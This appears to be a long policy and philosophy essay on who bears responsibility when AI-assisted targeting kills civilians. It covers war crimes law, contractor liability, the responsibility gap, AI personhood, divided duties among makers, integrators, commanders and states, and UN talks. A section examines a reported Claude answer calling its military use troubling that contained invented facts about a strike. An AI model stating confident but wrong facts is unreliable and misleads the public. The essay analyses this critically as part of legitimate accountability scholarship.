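In 2014, the lawyers Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack considered developers' liability for war crimes. In a passage quoted by the website Rethinking SLIC, they observe that a highly autonomous weapon may partly or fully displace soldiers from their traditional roles. Bo cites them for the claim that programmers can control both the general range of things a weapon might do and its specific behaviour and effects. If that is right, a developer takes over some of the soldier's decisions and has more reason to answer for them.

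The mental element of war crimes probably rules out most prosecutions of makers. A programmer who deliberately designs a weapon to attack civilians can commit a war crime, but makers are far more likely to kill civilians by mistake, and Bo explains that negligence is not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, which means consciously taking a serious risk, for the crime of indiscriminate attacks, but lawyers still dispute whether it is enough under the Rome Statute. If it is not, Bo concludes, programmers would escape responsibility in most of the cases one would expect. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, extends the point to everyone involved, arguing that no one is criminally liable if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. The moral argument requires only that the maker could have foreseen the harm, so a maker may deserve blame for a death without having committed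 a crime.

### Aiding someone else's crime

A prosecutor might instead accuse the programmer of helping a commander commit a crime. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers anyone who aids or abets a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, including by providing the means. Help given before the attack can count, so the time between the programming and the attack matters less.

The purpose requirement is the main difficulty. A company that sells targeting software usually wants to earn money and see the product work, and it can know that a customer might misuse the software without wanting to help with that misuse. The Yugoslav tribunal generally asked whether the helper knew that they were assisting a crime, which is easier to prove than purpose. Article 25(3)(d) comes closer to that standard. It covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose,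 and knowing that the group intends to commit the crime can be enough.

Both provisions also require a crime to which the programmer contributed. A commander's honest mistake about a target is not a war crime, so a programmer who contributed to it has not aided one. Liability for aiding therefore covers a programmer who adjusts a system for officers they know are targeting civilians, but not a careless maker whose faulty software misleads a careful officer.

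### Civil claims, weapon reviews and the EU AI Act

Criminal law reaches few makers, so other kinds of law may be more useful. The Asser Institute's *In or out of control?*, a summary of Bo's research, reports her view that civil liability, product liability, state responsibility and, in some countries, corporate criminal responsibility often suit autonomous systems better. Bo also worries that overemphasizing criminal punishment could hold back technology that might reduce civilian casualties.

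In the United States, military suppliers have a strong defence against civil claims. In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter copilot sued the manufacturer after his son drowned in a crash at sea. He argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers known to the contractor but not to the government.

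The defence rests partly on the sensible idea that a supplier should not be liable for a design choice the government made. A targeting program built to the Pentagon's detailed order could fit that idea well. A general language model fits less well, because the maker trained it for the public and the government bought it finished. The maker might struggle to show that any official approved precise specifications for the tendency that caused the harm. The duty to warn applies to both products. A company that saw its software recommend schools as targets in trials and told nobody would lose the defence, unless the government already knew.

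People killed in an attack abroad have a weaker legal position than an American copilot. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the passengers sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claims in Koohi v. United States (1992). The government is immune from claims over its forces' combat activities in wartime, and the court reasoned that claims against the weapon's makers would impose a duty of care where Congress wanted none. Families from Minab who sued a software company in an American court would probably face the same argument.

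Another approach is to hold the state responsible for accepting a maker's bad choices. SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that a private developer's conduct normally does not count as the state's own. But a state that fields a new weapon without an adequate legal review breaches its own duty, whoever designed the weapon. This gives the state a reason to question the maker before buying, but a weak one, because states have few agreed standards for such reviews and need not publish the results. SIPRI adds that software that keeps learning may need repeated reviews, and that nobody has settled how large a change should trigger a new one.

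The European Union's AI Act regulates makers of AI systems, but Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, points out that a European maker that refuses a military use therefore has only its contract to rely on. Because the exclusion covers only exclusively military or security uses, a company that sells the same general model to hospitals and to an army must still follow the Act in its civilian business. The exclusion also does not protect makers from prosecution or civil claims. It mainly harms victims by making evidence harder to obtain, because the Act's duties to manage risks and keep technical records for high-risk civilian systems do not apply to purely military ones.

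### What makers can be expected to foresee

Makers of general-purpose models can object that they do not see what their customers do. An armed force may run the model on a classified network, the integrator may write its instructions, and the maker may never see a target list. Anthropic, whose model ran inside Maven, could make this objection.

A maker can foresee a kind of use without watching it happen. A company that signs a contract with an armed force knows that armed forces carry out attacks. It can ask which tasks the customer has in mind, test the model on invented examples of those tasks and report the results without learning any secrets. Ignorance is a poor excuse for a maker that skipped tests a competent maker would have run. The objection is sound where the customer conceals the use, as in the pensions example, or where someone copies a model against its maker's wishes and the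 maker had no reason to expect it.

Some makers may say that they cannot predict what their own products will do, let alone their customers. According to a Future of Life Institute article on the philosopher Peter Asaro's views, even programmers and manufacturers may not know what their machines will do. But a maker who knows this can tell the customer, and can decline to sell the system for choosing targets. This reply gives a stronger reason to blame the maker for selling an unpredictable system than for one particular death, a weakness it shares with Calderonio's case against the commander who presses the start button.

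Outsiders can seldom prove what a maker foresaw. Murray-Rust and colleagues observe that companies publish statements about how they intend their models to behave, while third parties produce most of the evidence about how the models do behave. It is therefore reasonable to expect the maker to produce its test results and its instructions to raters after a wrongful death. This duty to explain can apply before anyone has shown that the maker was at fault.

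### Whether blaming makers excuses soldiers

People often worry that soldiers will blame the software. Overcash (2024) argues that programmers should not be accountable, partly because preventing war crimes is the commander's duty.

That duty does not cancel the maker's, because blaming one party does not reduce the blame on another. If a mechanic knowingly returns a car with bad brakes and the driver speeds, both are to blame. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) suggests that a notion of collective responsibility may help with these weapons. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that it is hard to credit or blame an autonomous weapon by itself for an outcome, because it operates alongside decision-support software, crewed vehicles and many people. An inquiry that also examines the maker's conduct has no reason to examine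 the officers' conduct less.

A self-driving car case suggests that makers may escape blame more easily than users. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was allegedly streaming television. Bo reports that American accident investigators found failings by both the driver and Uber. Prosecutors charged the driver, but the criminal investigation of Uber ended without charges. One case proves little, and the driver may well have deserved the charge, but here the driver's fault did more to protect Uber than Uber's fault did to protect the driver.

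The worry is stronger when nobody can tell who did what. SIPRI warns that a failure early in the chain can make it hard for a commander to act lawfully later and for anyone to find where the breach occurred. Officers and companies could then blame each other. Investigators can limit this by asking each of them about their own conduct. In the example of the company that hid its trials, the officers would have to explain why nobody looked at the newer photograph, and the company why it sold the software without a warning.

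## The view that no one can fairly be blamed, or that the system itself should be

After a wrongful death, it may turn out that the officers and the company all gave honest accounts and took reasonable care. Some philosophers expect this to become common as machines learn, and conclude that we can't fairly blame anyone for some deaths. A smaller group would make the machine itself bear the consequences.

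### Matthias on machines that learn

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, starts from ordinary machines. If a car works as its manual describes and hits someone, we hold the driver responsible. If the brakes fail, the driver had too little control, and we look to the manufacturer instead. He argues that machines that learn upset this arrangement:

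1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict, even in principle, what it will do.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for it, morally or legally.
4. Society will not realistically give up such machines, so it faces harms that the traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover.

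The second step is weaker for today's language models than for a machine that keeps learning in use. A model's weights normally stay fixed between updates, so the maker can test the same model the customer will run. But nobody can test every input, and an integrator's instructions can bring out behaviour that the maker's tests missed.

The argument also depends on what counts as predicting. A maker can learn from trials how often its software mistakes civilian buildings for military ones, even if nobody knows which building will be next. Matthias's argument is strongest for kinds of harm that no reasonable trial would have revealed. He also does not seem to think the gap excuses companies. Nearly twenty years later, he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

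### Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons

Matthias expected society to keep the machines. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, treated the gap as a reason not to send them to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not mistaken them for anyone else. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge the pilot with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom they should charge here, and argues as follows:

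1. Fighting a just war requires that there be someone whom we can justly hold responsible for the deaths that occur in it.
2. We cannot justly hold the programmers responsible, because an autonomous weapon will make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Parents are in a similar position once their children have grown up.
3. We cannot justly hold the commander responsible, because the order to use the weapon does not determine which targets it selects.
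4. We cannot hold the machine responsible, because it cannot suffer, and so nothing we do to it amounts to punishment.
5. There is no better candidate.
6. An armed force that uses such weapons therefore causes deaths for which nobody is responsible, and using them is unethical.

Sparrow's argument starts from the rules of just conduct in war. He bases this step on respect, arguing that the least we owe our enemies is that somebody accepts responsibility for killing them.

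The argument applies only to a weapon that is independent enough to act on its own reasons but too unlike a person for punishment to make sense. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who makes choices but is not fully responsible for them. Robillard allows only two options, a genuine agent or a human institution, and such a weapon is neither. Many of the systems that armed forces use today are far less independent, because they only propose targets for an officer to approve.

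### Which step the critics reject

If a bridge collapses in a flood smaller than it was designed to withstand, the engineer or the builder is probably at fault. If a far larger flood brings it down, perhaps nobody is, and we do not conclude that it was wrong to build the bridge. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller apply this reasoning to autonomous weapons. Regulators would set how reliable such a weapon must be. If it kills wrongly because the manufacturer missed that standard, or because a commander used it for something it was not built for, someone is to blame. If it meets the standard and still kills the wrong person, there may be no one to blame. Simpson and Müller deny that this makes the weapon impermissible, so they reject the first step of Sparrow's argument. They think the moral question is whether the weapon distributes the risks of war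 fairly.

This is a good answer to the claim that every wrongful death needs a culprit, since wars have always included accidents. It is less comforting in practice, because people who live near a bridge usually benefit from it and can vote out the government that regulates it, while civilians in an enemy country can do neither. A standard also has to exist before anyone can fail to meet it, and SIPRI found that states have few agreed standards for reviewing weapons.

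In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the step about the commander. He argues that a commander can control whether a weapon does harm without choosing each target, much as superiors control what their subordinates do. In his view, the commander has control if the harm depends reliably on the orders they give. For example, sending the weapon to an empty stretch of sea has a different result from sending it to a crowded town. But blame requires foresight as well as control, so this reply makes a stronger case for blaming a commander who chose the town than one whose weapon behaved unexpectedly over the sea.

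In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm argues that self-driving cars and military robots have a kind of agency but don't act alone. They act in collaboration with people who set their goals, supervise them and can stop them. This undermines Sparrow's reason for excusing the programmers and the commander, that the weapon's choices are its own. Nyholm would assign responsibility by looking at who supervises the machine and who can update it. If a weapon's maker updates its software every month, that may well include people at the maker. Calderonio counts Nyholm among those who think the gap is real but solvable.

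Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he rejects an assumption behind both Matthias's argument and Sparrow's, that no one can be held responsible unless someone had full control. Holding people responsible includes asking for reasons, demanding changes and criticizing character, as well as punishing. A minister can owe the public an explanation for a death that no minister could have prevented. Tigard is right that these practices survive when blame is in doubt, and they cover much of what accountability requires. But a minister's explanation does not answer Sparrow's question of whom to put on trial for killing the prisoners.

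### The retribution gap

When someone suffers a serious wrong, people want the wrongdoer to suffer for it. If a robot did the harm and no human deserves punishment, that desire has no proper target. John Danaher calls this the retribution gap in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). Compensation does not close the gap, because a family can be compensated in full and still want someone punished for the death.

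Danaher's gap is a mismatch between what people want and what anyone deserves, so it could be large even if philosophers solved Matthias's problem. He expects people to look for scapegoats and to lose trust in the law if it gives them none. Scapegoating is also the danger in Elish's moral crumple zone. Danaher adds that opponents of retribution might welcome the gap as a chance to persuade people to want something else from the law.

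The size of the gap after a strike depends on the facts. If officials ignored warnings, people who want someone punished have a proper target, and talk of a gap would only help those officials. Deciding too early that nobody is to blame can do as much damage as scapegoating someone, because it ends the inquiry that might have found who was responsible.

### Whether the system can be accountable

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules that govern those changes. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the level of detail at which one looks at it. Someone who reads the code of a game-playing program sees fixed instructions, while an opponent sees a player that learns. If an agent's actions can cause moral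 good or harm, they call it a moral agent, even if it has no mind.

They then separate accountability from moral responsibility, which people usually treat as the same thing. In their sense, an agent is accountable if it is the source of the harm and we can properly correct it, for example by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. To be morally responsible, it would also need intentions and some understanding of what it did. A targeting program could therefore be accountable for a death without being morally responsible for it. With this distinction, an inquiry can state that the software caused the harm and must change, without first settling whether anyone deserves blame.

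They use "accountable" to mean much less than people mean by it after a wrongful death. Deleting a faulty program protects others from harm, but so does withdrawing a batch of faulty shells, and nobody thinks that holds the shells accountable. Punishment normally takes away something the offender cares about and conveys condemnation the offender can understand. To make amends, an offender gives something up for the victim or changes out of regret. A program owns nothing and loses nothing by apologizing. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and credits Sparrow with its fullest version.

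The law can sometimes hold something without a mind responsible, as it does when it fines a company. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) proposed five criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense, which he hoped would avoid the puzzles about mind and body. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, which makes AI systems, go further in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate and assign as it finds useful. On their view, an AI system might be subject to sanctions and able to sign contracts without having a vote, and nobody would first have to decide whether it is conscious.

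Leibo and colleagues base their model on maritime law. A ship can do great harm while its owner hides abroad behind a chain of companies, so courts let claimants sue the ship itself. If the owner does not appear, the court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues consider an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. A court could seize its money or shut down its software. They suggest that such sanctions might deter other agents, satisfy the human desire for retribution, take a faulty system out of use, or correct its behaviour. Agents that can copy themselves and return under a new name would escape these sanctions, so the scheme also needs a register of identities that are hard to shed.

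The proposal to let people sue software is sensible when the software has no owner, but a state owns the targeting system in its military headquarters. Victims can identify the state and it has money to pay them, so by the paper's own test of usefulness, they would gain little from suing the software. Leibo and colleagues revive a Roman legal arrangement in which a slave traded with a separate fund and the owner was liable only up to the value of that fund. A fund attached to each military system could pay families who cannot get into an American court. But a state can set up such a fund without treating the software as a person, and if the fund capped what the state owed, victims might end up with less. Leibo and colleagues also assume that others have already made the companies behind the underlying language models accountable, which is much of what is in dispute here.

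### Whose values the system acts on

Sparrow's argument requires a machine that acts on its own reasons, and so does any serious proposal to blame one. That requirement is hard to meet if systems inherit their makers' values. If a maker trains a model to rank an enemy headquarters above the safety of the clinic next door, the priority belongs to the maker, and blaming the model would be like blaming a letter for the threat written in it. Inheritance closes the responsibility gap in this case because the priority traces back to a human decision.

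The same reasoning helps the maker when the model fails to inherit its values. A company might train its model to protect clinics, test it carefully, and find after a strike that it had learned to favour headquarters. The company did not choose that priority, and the commander relied on the company's tests. Both have a better excuse than before, so the gap in responsibility widens. The model is still not a fit target for blame, because the fact that nobody gave it this priority does not mean it chose the priority itself.

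People also get their values from others, and we still blame them. An adult can usually examine what their parents taught them and give it up, so Sparrow's comparison with parents is persuasive when applied to humans. A model can write a criticism of its own training, but the maker decides whether to retrain it. The maker can also test the model on thousands of invented cases before release and correct it later, and no parent has that much power over a grown child. A maker whose model picked up an unwanted value therefore has less of an excuse than Sparrow's comparison suggests.

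A company that credits its training for a model's good behaviour needs evidence before it blames the model, rather than that training, for bad behaviour.

### What Claude's answer to Shane Harris can show

In April 2026, Shane Harris, who covers national security for The Atlantic, told an audience at De Balie, a cultural centre in Amsterdam, that he had asked Claude how it felt about the US military using it to select targets. He read out the reply, in which Claude said it found this "genuinely troubling" and as far from its purpose as it could imagine.

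Published accounts agree on that much but differ on the rest. In The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War*, the answer refers to the deaths of more than 170 children at a school in Tehran. Fair Observer's *Is Anthropic the AI Messiah or a “Supply Chain Risk?”* (2026) says more than 180. It also has Claude describe its concern as "the right performance, not a performance of concern". AI Included's *When An AI Said No* has "the right response", which makes more sense. AI Included's article presents its text as a transcript of De Balie's video, but it lacks both passages about the school that appear in Fair Observer's longer version and shows no sign of a cut. Claude wrote AI Included's article in conversation with a man named Julian, so it is poor evidence for the wording and is not independent evidence of Claude's values.

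Fair Observer's writer asked Claude the same question as Harris and again got the phrase "genuinely troubling", this time about using AI to select people to kill without robust human judgement and legal oversight. Two similar answers suggest a stable tendency to criticize this use, at least in ordinary conversation. The answer to Harris also described Claude's purpose as being helpful, harmless and honest, a formula that Anthropic has long used for its training aims. That is consistent with Claude taking on its maker's values, though it could also have picked up the formula from the many web pages that repeat it.

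Nobody can tell from the answer whether Claude feels anything. Claude's assurance that its concern isn't a performance comes from the same training as the concern, so it adds no evidence. Harris's question also invited a reaction by asking how Claude felt and assuming that it selects targets. A question about protecting soldiers from attack might have drawn a warmer reply.

The answer was also not testimony about the war, because a model in a chat window has no memory of what other copies did on a military network. When Fair Observer repeated the question, Claude said it did not know about Anthropic's current military contracts. Harris spoke about six weeks after the strike, so the details in his version probably came from a web search or from the conversation itself. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next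 Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026).

The New Republic objects mainly to factual errors in Claude's answer. The school was in Minab, a 16-hour drive from Tehran, and many of the dead were adults. An Iranian prosecutor counted 120 pupils among 156 dead. The magazine calls the errors lies and says that whatever bots say about ethics "is surely not what ethics is". It faults Claude for being a bad computer and sees no need for it to beg for forgiveness.

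The corrections are sound, and they are a reason not to treat the answer as a considered moral judgement, since someone truly troubled by a massacre would probably know where it happened. "Lies" is too strong a word, because a lie requires an intention to deceive, and the magazine itself quotes an Anthropic employee saying that such models tend to make things up. The magazine also suggests that the military trusted Claude's data on the morning of the strike, but a mistake in a chat is weak evidence for that, and the preliminary inquiry blamed outdated target coding.

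Part of the answer can be judged regardless of who or what produced it. In Fair Observer's version, Claude argued, as many human critics do, that people who glance at each of hundreds of recommendations are ratifying them and not really deciding. Claude also said that it has no control over how Anthropic licenses it or how governments use it. If that is true, Claude does not meet the requirement that blame depends on control, at least for the decision to put it in a headquarters.

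A model that condemns targeting in conversation could still rank targets when an integrator instructs it to. A more useful test would be to give the model those instructions and a list of proposed targets with one outdated entry, and record whether it ranks the entry, questions it or refuses the task.

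## The view that responsibility is divided among makers, integrators, commanders and states

Inquiries into government failures often find that dozens of officials contributed and that none of them made the decisive choice. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He rejected two common answers: blaming whoever is at the top, which excuses subordinates who knew better, and blaming the organisation as a whole, which treats the clerk who objected like the colleague who went along. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what they contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

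The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The causes included faulty code, missing hardware safeguards, weak testing and a manufacturer that was slow to believe the hospitals. Nissenbaum named three other obstacles to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and firms claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it.

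On this view, makers, integrators, commanders and states can all be responsible for the same wrongful death, each for its own part. An inquiry then needs a way to tell which of them deserve blame.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will. In that theory, people control an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Applied to machines, the theory gives two conditions, neither of which requires anyone to watch a screen at the moment of attack.

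The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, calls these two parts reason-tracking and world-tracking. If the reason for an attack disappears, the system's behaviour has to change.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Without the words "in a position to", people could avoid responsibility by not learning how the system works.

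Suppose a company trains a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, on aerial photographs of a desert war. Its four categories are car, truck, tank and missile launcher. An integrator connects it to a drone's video feed and a targeting display. Two years later a brigade uses the system over farmland, where a tractor is towing a crop sprayer with its arms folded upright. The classifier gives each category a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Because it has no category for tractors or for "something else", all of the probability is divided among the four categories it has. The display shows "launcher, 91 percent". An officer approves the strike, which kills the tractor's driver.

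The classifier's output tracks the relevant facts over the desert, but over farmland it gives the same answer for a launcher and a tractor. There it also fails to track the commander's reasons. The brigade's orders are to hold fire when in doubt, but the display shows almost no doubt because the percentage only compares the four categories with one another. The software can therefore meet the condition in one place and fail it in another, so a maker cannot certify meaningful human control without knowing where the customer will use the product.

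The tracking condition is less clear about whose reasons count when people in the chain disagree. The maker might have trained the classifier to treat a missed launcher as worse than a false alarm, while the commander would rather miss a launcher than kill a farmer. The classifier would then inherit the maker's priority instead of following the commander's, which would itself be a failure of tracking. The law settles part of the disagreement, since neither preference overrides the duty to take precautions for civilians.

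Tracing is harder to judge in this case. The maker's engineers know that the images came from a desert, but not where the brigade is. The brigade's intelligence officer doesn't know what the training images showed, but does know that the area is full of tractors. Together they knew enough to prevent the death, but neither did alone. If the integrator had a description of the images and knew the brigade's destination, one of its engineers could have understood the risk, and the death can be traced to that engineer even if they never opened the file. If nobody could have understood the risk, tracing fails, and whoever fielded the system without making sure that somebody understood the risk has to explain why.

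The condition requires only one such person, so it works better as a test of a system's design than as a rule for dividing blame. Investigators who stopped at the engineer would miss everyone else who could have acted.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the gap Matthias described is only one of four, and that gaps can also arise with software that does not learn. A culpability gap exists if nobody can fairly be blamed for the tractor driver's death. A moral accountability gap exists if the officer who approved the strike cannot tell the family why the tractor looked like a launcher. A public accountability gap exists if citizens cannot get an explanation from the institutions that act for them. An active responsibility gap arises before anyone is hurt, when nobody is aware, able or motivated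 enough to prevent the harm.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. After Minab, the preliminary inquiry partly explained the mistake, but by late September the United States had not released its full investigation. That is a public accountability gap, regardless of the investigation's findings on blame. Conversely, a government can publish a complete account of a death for which nobody deserves blame.

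Adding a human supervisor does not by itself close these gaps. According to research Longo cites, effective oversight requires the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The officer looking at "91 percent" had the power to refuse but lacked the knowledge that would have given them a reason to.

### What each party chose, could foresee and could stop

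The table below is an analysis of the tractor strike under two assumptions. The first is that the maker described its training images accurately in a technical annex. The second is that the integrator read the annex and knew where the brigade was going, but left the description out of the operators' manual.

| Party | What it chose | What it could foresee | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Desert images, four categories and no "unknown" answer | Errors on unfamiliar terrain, but not this deployment | The sale, or use on untested terrain through the contract; little after delivery |
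| Integrator | A display with a bare percentage, and a manual without the warning | That the classifier might mistake farm machinery for weapons | Delivery, or use outside tested areas through a software lock |
| Commander | To use the classifier over farmland and accept one officer's approval | That there would be tractors and that software errs, but not why this program would | Any single strike, for example by requiring a second source |
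| State | To buy the system and let units move it between regions without new tests | That equipment tested in one region would be used in another | The whole deployment |

The integrator has the most to explain, because only it had both facts. If it had passed on the warning and the brigade had ignored it, the commander would bear most of the blame. If the maker had described its images as "varied terrain", the maker would be most at fault. If the defence ministry had cancelled local trials to save time, an inquiry should start with the officials who cancelled them. In the version in the table, the maker also bears some blame, since a competent maker might have included an "unknown" answer in a product meant for choosing targets.

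### Integrators as the neglected party

Public debate concentrates on makers and users. Müller and colleagues argue that this overlooks integrators, and that technology often fails at the point where people use it. In the Second World War, American codebreakers uncovered Japan's plan to attack Midway partly because Japanese operators reused codewords. More recently, senior American officials accidentally added a journalist to a group on the messaging app Signal in which they discussed a coming strike on Yemen. The app's encryption worked as designed, but one official's phone had stored a wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion. Müller and colleagues think that trained integrators would have noticed the danger beforehand.

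They set out ten areas of work for integrators, from asking whether to build the system at all to planning for emergencies, and apply them to an imaginary government that wants an off-the-shelf language model to advise on going to war. The integrator has to find out what it can about the training data. It can adjust the model only slightly, so biases from the original training are hard to remove. It should log inputs and outputs, tell users where the model is unreliable, check its advice against independent systems, watch for updates that could disrupt the integration, and be able to shut the model down. The largest makers publish long test reports, so Müller and colleagues go too far in saying that off-the-shelf models come with practically no documentation. But testing how a model behaves with the public reveals little about how it would rank targets.

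Integrators of targeting software have less excuse than those in the imaginary case. Decisions to go to war are rare, and nobody can find out what would have happened otherwise. An armed force may make thousands of targeting decisions in a campaign and can check many of them afterwards, so an integrator can measure how often the software is wrong if the armed force shares the results.

Integrators have limited power, because senior users outrank them and can go back to the public version of a model if the safeguards annoy them. An integrator who is held responsible without any authority to refuse would be another of Elish's crumple zones. Longo cites the principle that responsibility should match a person's actual ability and authority. That principle would reduce the blame on a junior contractor whose warning a general ignored, but would reduce it less for a large company like Palantir,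 which can decline a contract.

### Whether sharing dilutes blame

Critics can object that dividing responsibility lets everyone blame someone else. Longo lists the excuses: designers built only an early framework, data scientists chose the best metrics, quality assurance found that the system met its requirements, implementers followed the protocol, managers relied on experts, lawmakers point to the certificate, and operators say that the system acted autonomously. All of these statements may be true. Dividing responsibility also weakens checks before any harm occurs, because people tend to check something less carefully when they expect a colleague to check it. The view that commanders and states answer for everything has a real advantage here, because a commander who alone has to answer for a system has no such excuse.

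Defenders of the divided view reply that an armed force and its suppliers can assign duties before anything goes wrong. The contract for the classifier could require the maker to list the terrain and vehicles in its images, and the integrator to test the software on pictures from each new region. Standing orders could require the commander to confirm every marked vehicle from a second source, and forbid units to use the classifier in a region until it has passed the tests there. After a death, investigators would ask whether each party had carried out its duties, and would not have to work out each party's share of the blame. These duties would also close much of the active responsibility gap, because somebody would know that checking was their job.

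Longo sketches such a scheme for teams of people and drone swarms, mainly in disaster response. Interface engineers must show uncertainty faithfully, and design reviews check that they do. Operators decide when to intervene, mission commanders set objectives and acceptable risks, and managers are responsible for training and for allocating roles. Logs, debriefings and audits record their performance. The scheme is only an illustration, and it assigns no responsibility to the people who choose the training data, so it would not cover the maker's part in the tractor strike.

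Some evidence suggests that people can write these duties down well. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for civilian software that compares what a generative system does with what each human role can know and control. Where there is a gap, the designers write a human oversight duty into the software's requirements. In a user study, experts gave the resulting requirements higher average scores than those from a standard method on six of seven measures of quality. Most participants were students, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real industrial project. The study also did not test whether anyone would follow the requirements.

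Duties that suit one mission may be useless in another. *Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025) presents the Military AI Responsibility Contextualization framework, which sorts missions by domain (land, sea, air, space or cyberspace), type of operation (offensive or defensive, each with or without physical force, or support) and phase of conflict (peace, the grey zone or high-intensity war). These combine into 75 contexts, and principles such as transparency mean something different in each. When an underwater vehicle may have found a mine, its operator needs to see in real time how likely the detection is to be correct. Satellite operators usually have hours or days to avoid a collision, so they can rely on detailed audits before and after.

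The framework would not have caught the mistake in the tractor case. A strike over desert and a strike over farmland can fall into the same one of the 75 contexts if they share a domain, type of operation and phase of conflict. Meerveld and Lindelauf stress that the physical environment matters, and their other proposals would help more. They want soldiers, engineers, lawyers and ethicists to discuss each use together, and they want a database of military AI failures. If the database recorded one tractor mistaken for a launcher, later makers and buyers could not easily claim that such errors were unforeseeable.

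Other proposals start earlier, with design. *Responsible by Design* (September 2025) is the report of GC REAIM, a global commission on military AI set up by the Dutch government and led by the former South Korean foreign minister Byung-se Yun. Van den Hoven helped to draft it, as did Michael Horowitz, who ran the experiments on automation bias. The report contains three guiding principles, five core recommendations and guidance for each stage of a system's life, with separate advice for states and industry. It calls for "responsibility by design", meaning that developers should build in compliance with ethics and law from the earliest stages. This approach would have suited the desert classifier, whose maker knew from the start that it was building a military product. A general language model has no military customer in its earliest stages, so much of the work would pass to the integrator.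 The report is not binding, though defence ministries including those of Britain, the Netherlands and Singapore commented on drafts.

Assigned duties have two weaknesses. Longo warns that logs and formal approvals can document control that nobody really has. No list of duties anticipates every danger, so somebody also needs a general duty to look for dangers the list has missed. Australia's Accountable Officers could hold that duty without taking over everyone else's, so an armed force can name one accountable person and still divide responsibility.

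### War torts

The tractor driver might have died even if everyone had done their duty. To deal with such deaths, Rebecca Crootof borrows from tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause. A company that uses explosives may have to pay for damage to its neighbours' houses however careful it was. In *War Torts* (2016), Crootof argued that a state should be liable on the same basis when its autonomous weapons commit serious violations of the laws of war, even if no human intended or foresaw them. Under a similar rule in space law, a state pays for damage its space objects cause on the ground, without proof of fault.

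This would remove the problem of many hands for the driver's family. They would have to show what the weapon did and whose it was, but not which engineer or officer made the mistake. The state could then try to recover the money from the maker or the integrator through its contracts, which would give it a reason to choose careful suppliers.

The 2016 proposal would probably not cover the tractor strike, because an officer approved it and because an honest mistake made after all feasible precautions may not violate the law. In a 2022 article, Crootof widened the proposal so that states would also pay for lawful acts of war that harm civilians. States have little wish to take on this expense, and the wider version would cost them far more. A rich state could also compensate every family without releasing any information, which would leave the public accountability gap open. War torts therefore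 work best alongside assigned duties and criminal trials.

### Where the UN talks stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts spent three years on a draft its chair proposed in 2024, according to a UN transcript of the chair's summary. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) lists the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control" among the points in dispute.

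The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. Software that recommends targets for a person to approve would fall outside this description, so an agreement based on it would not have covered the tractor strike. Nor would it have covered the Minab strike, if the American account that humans made the final decisions is correct.

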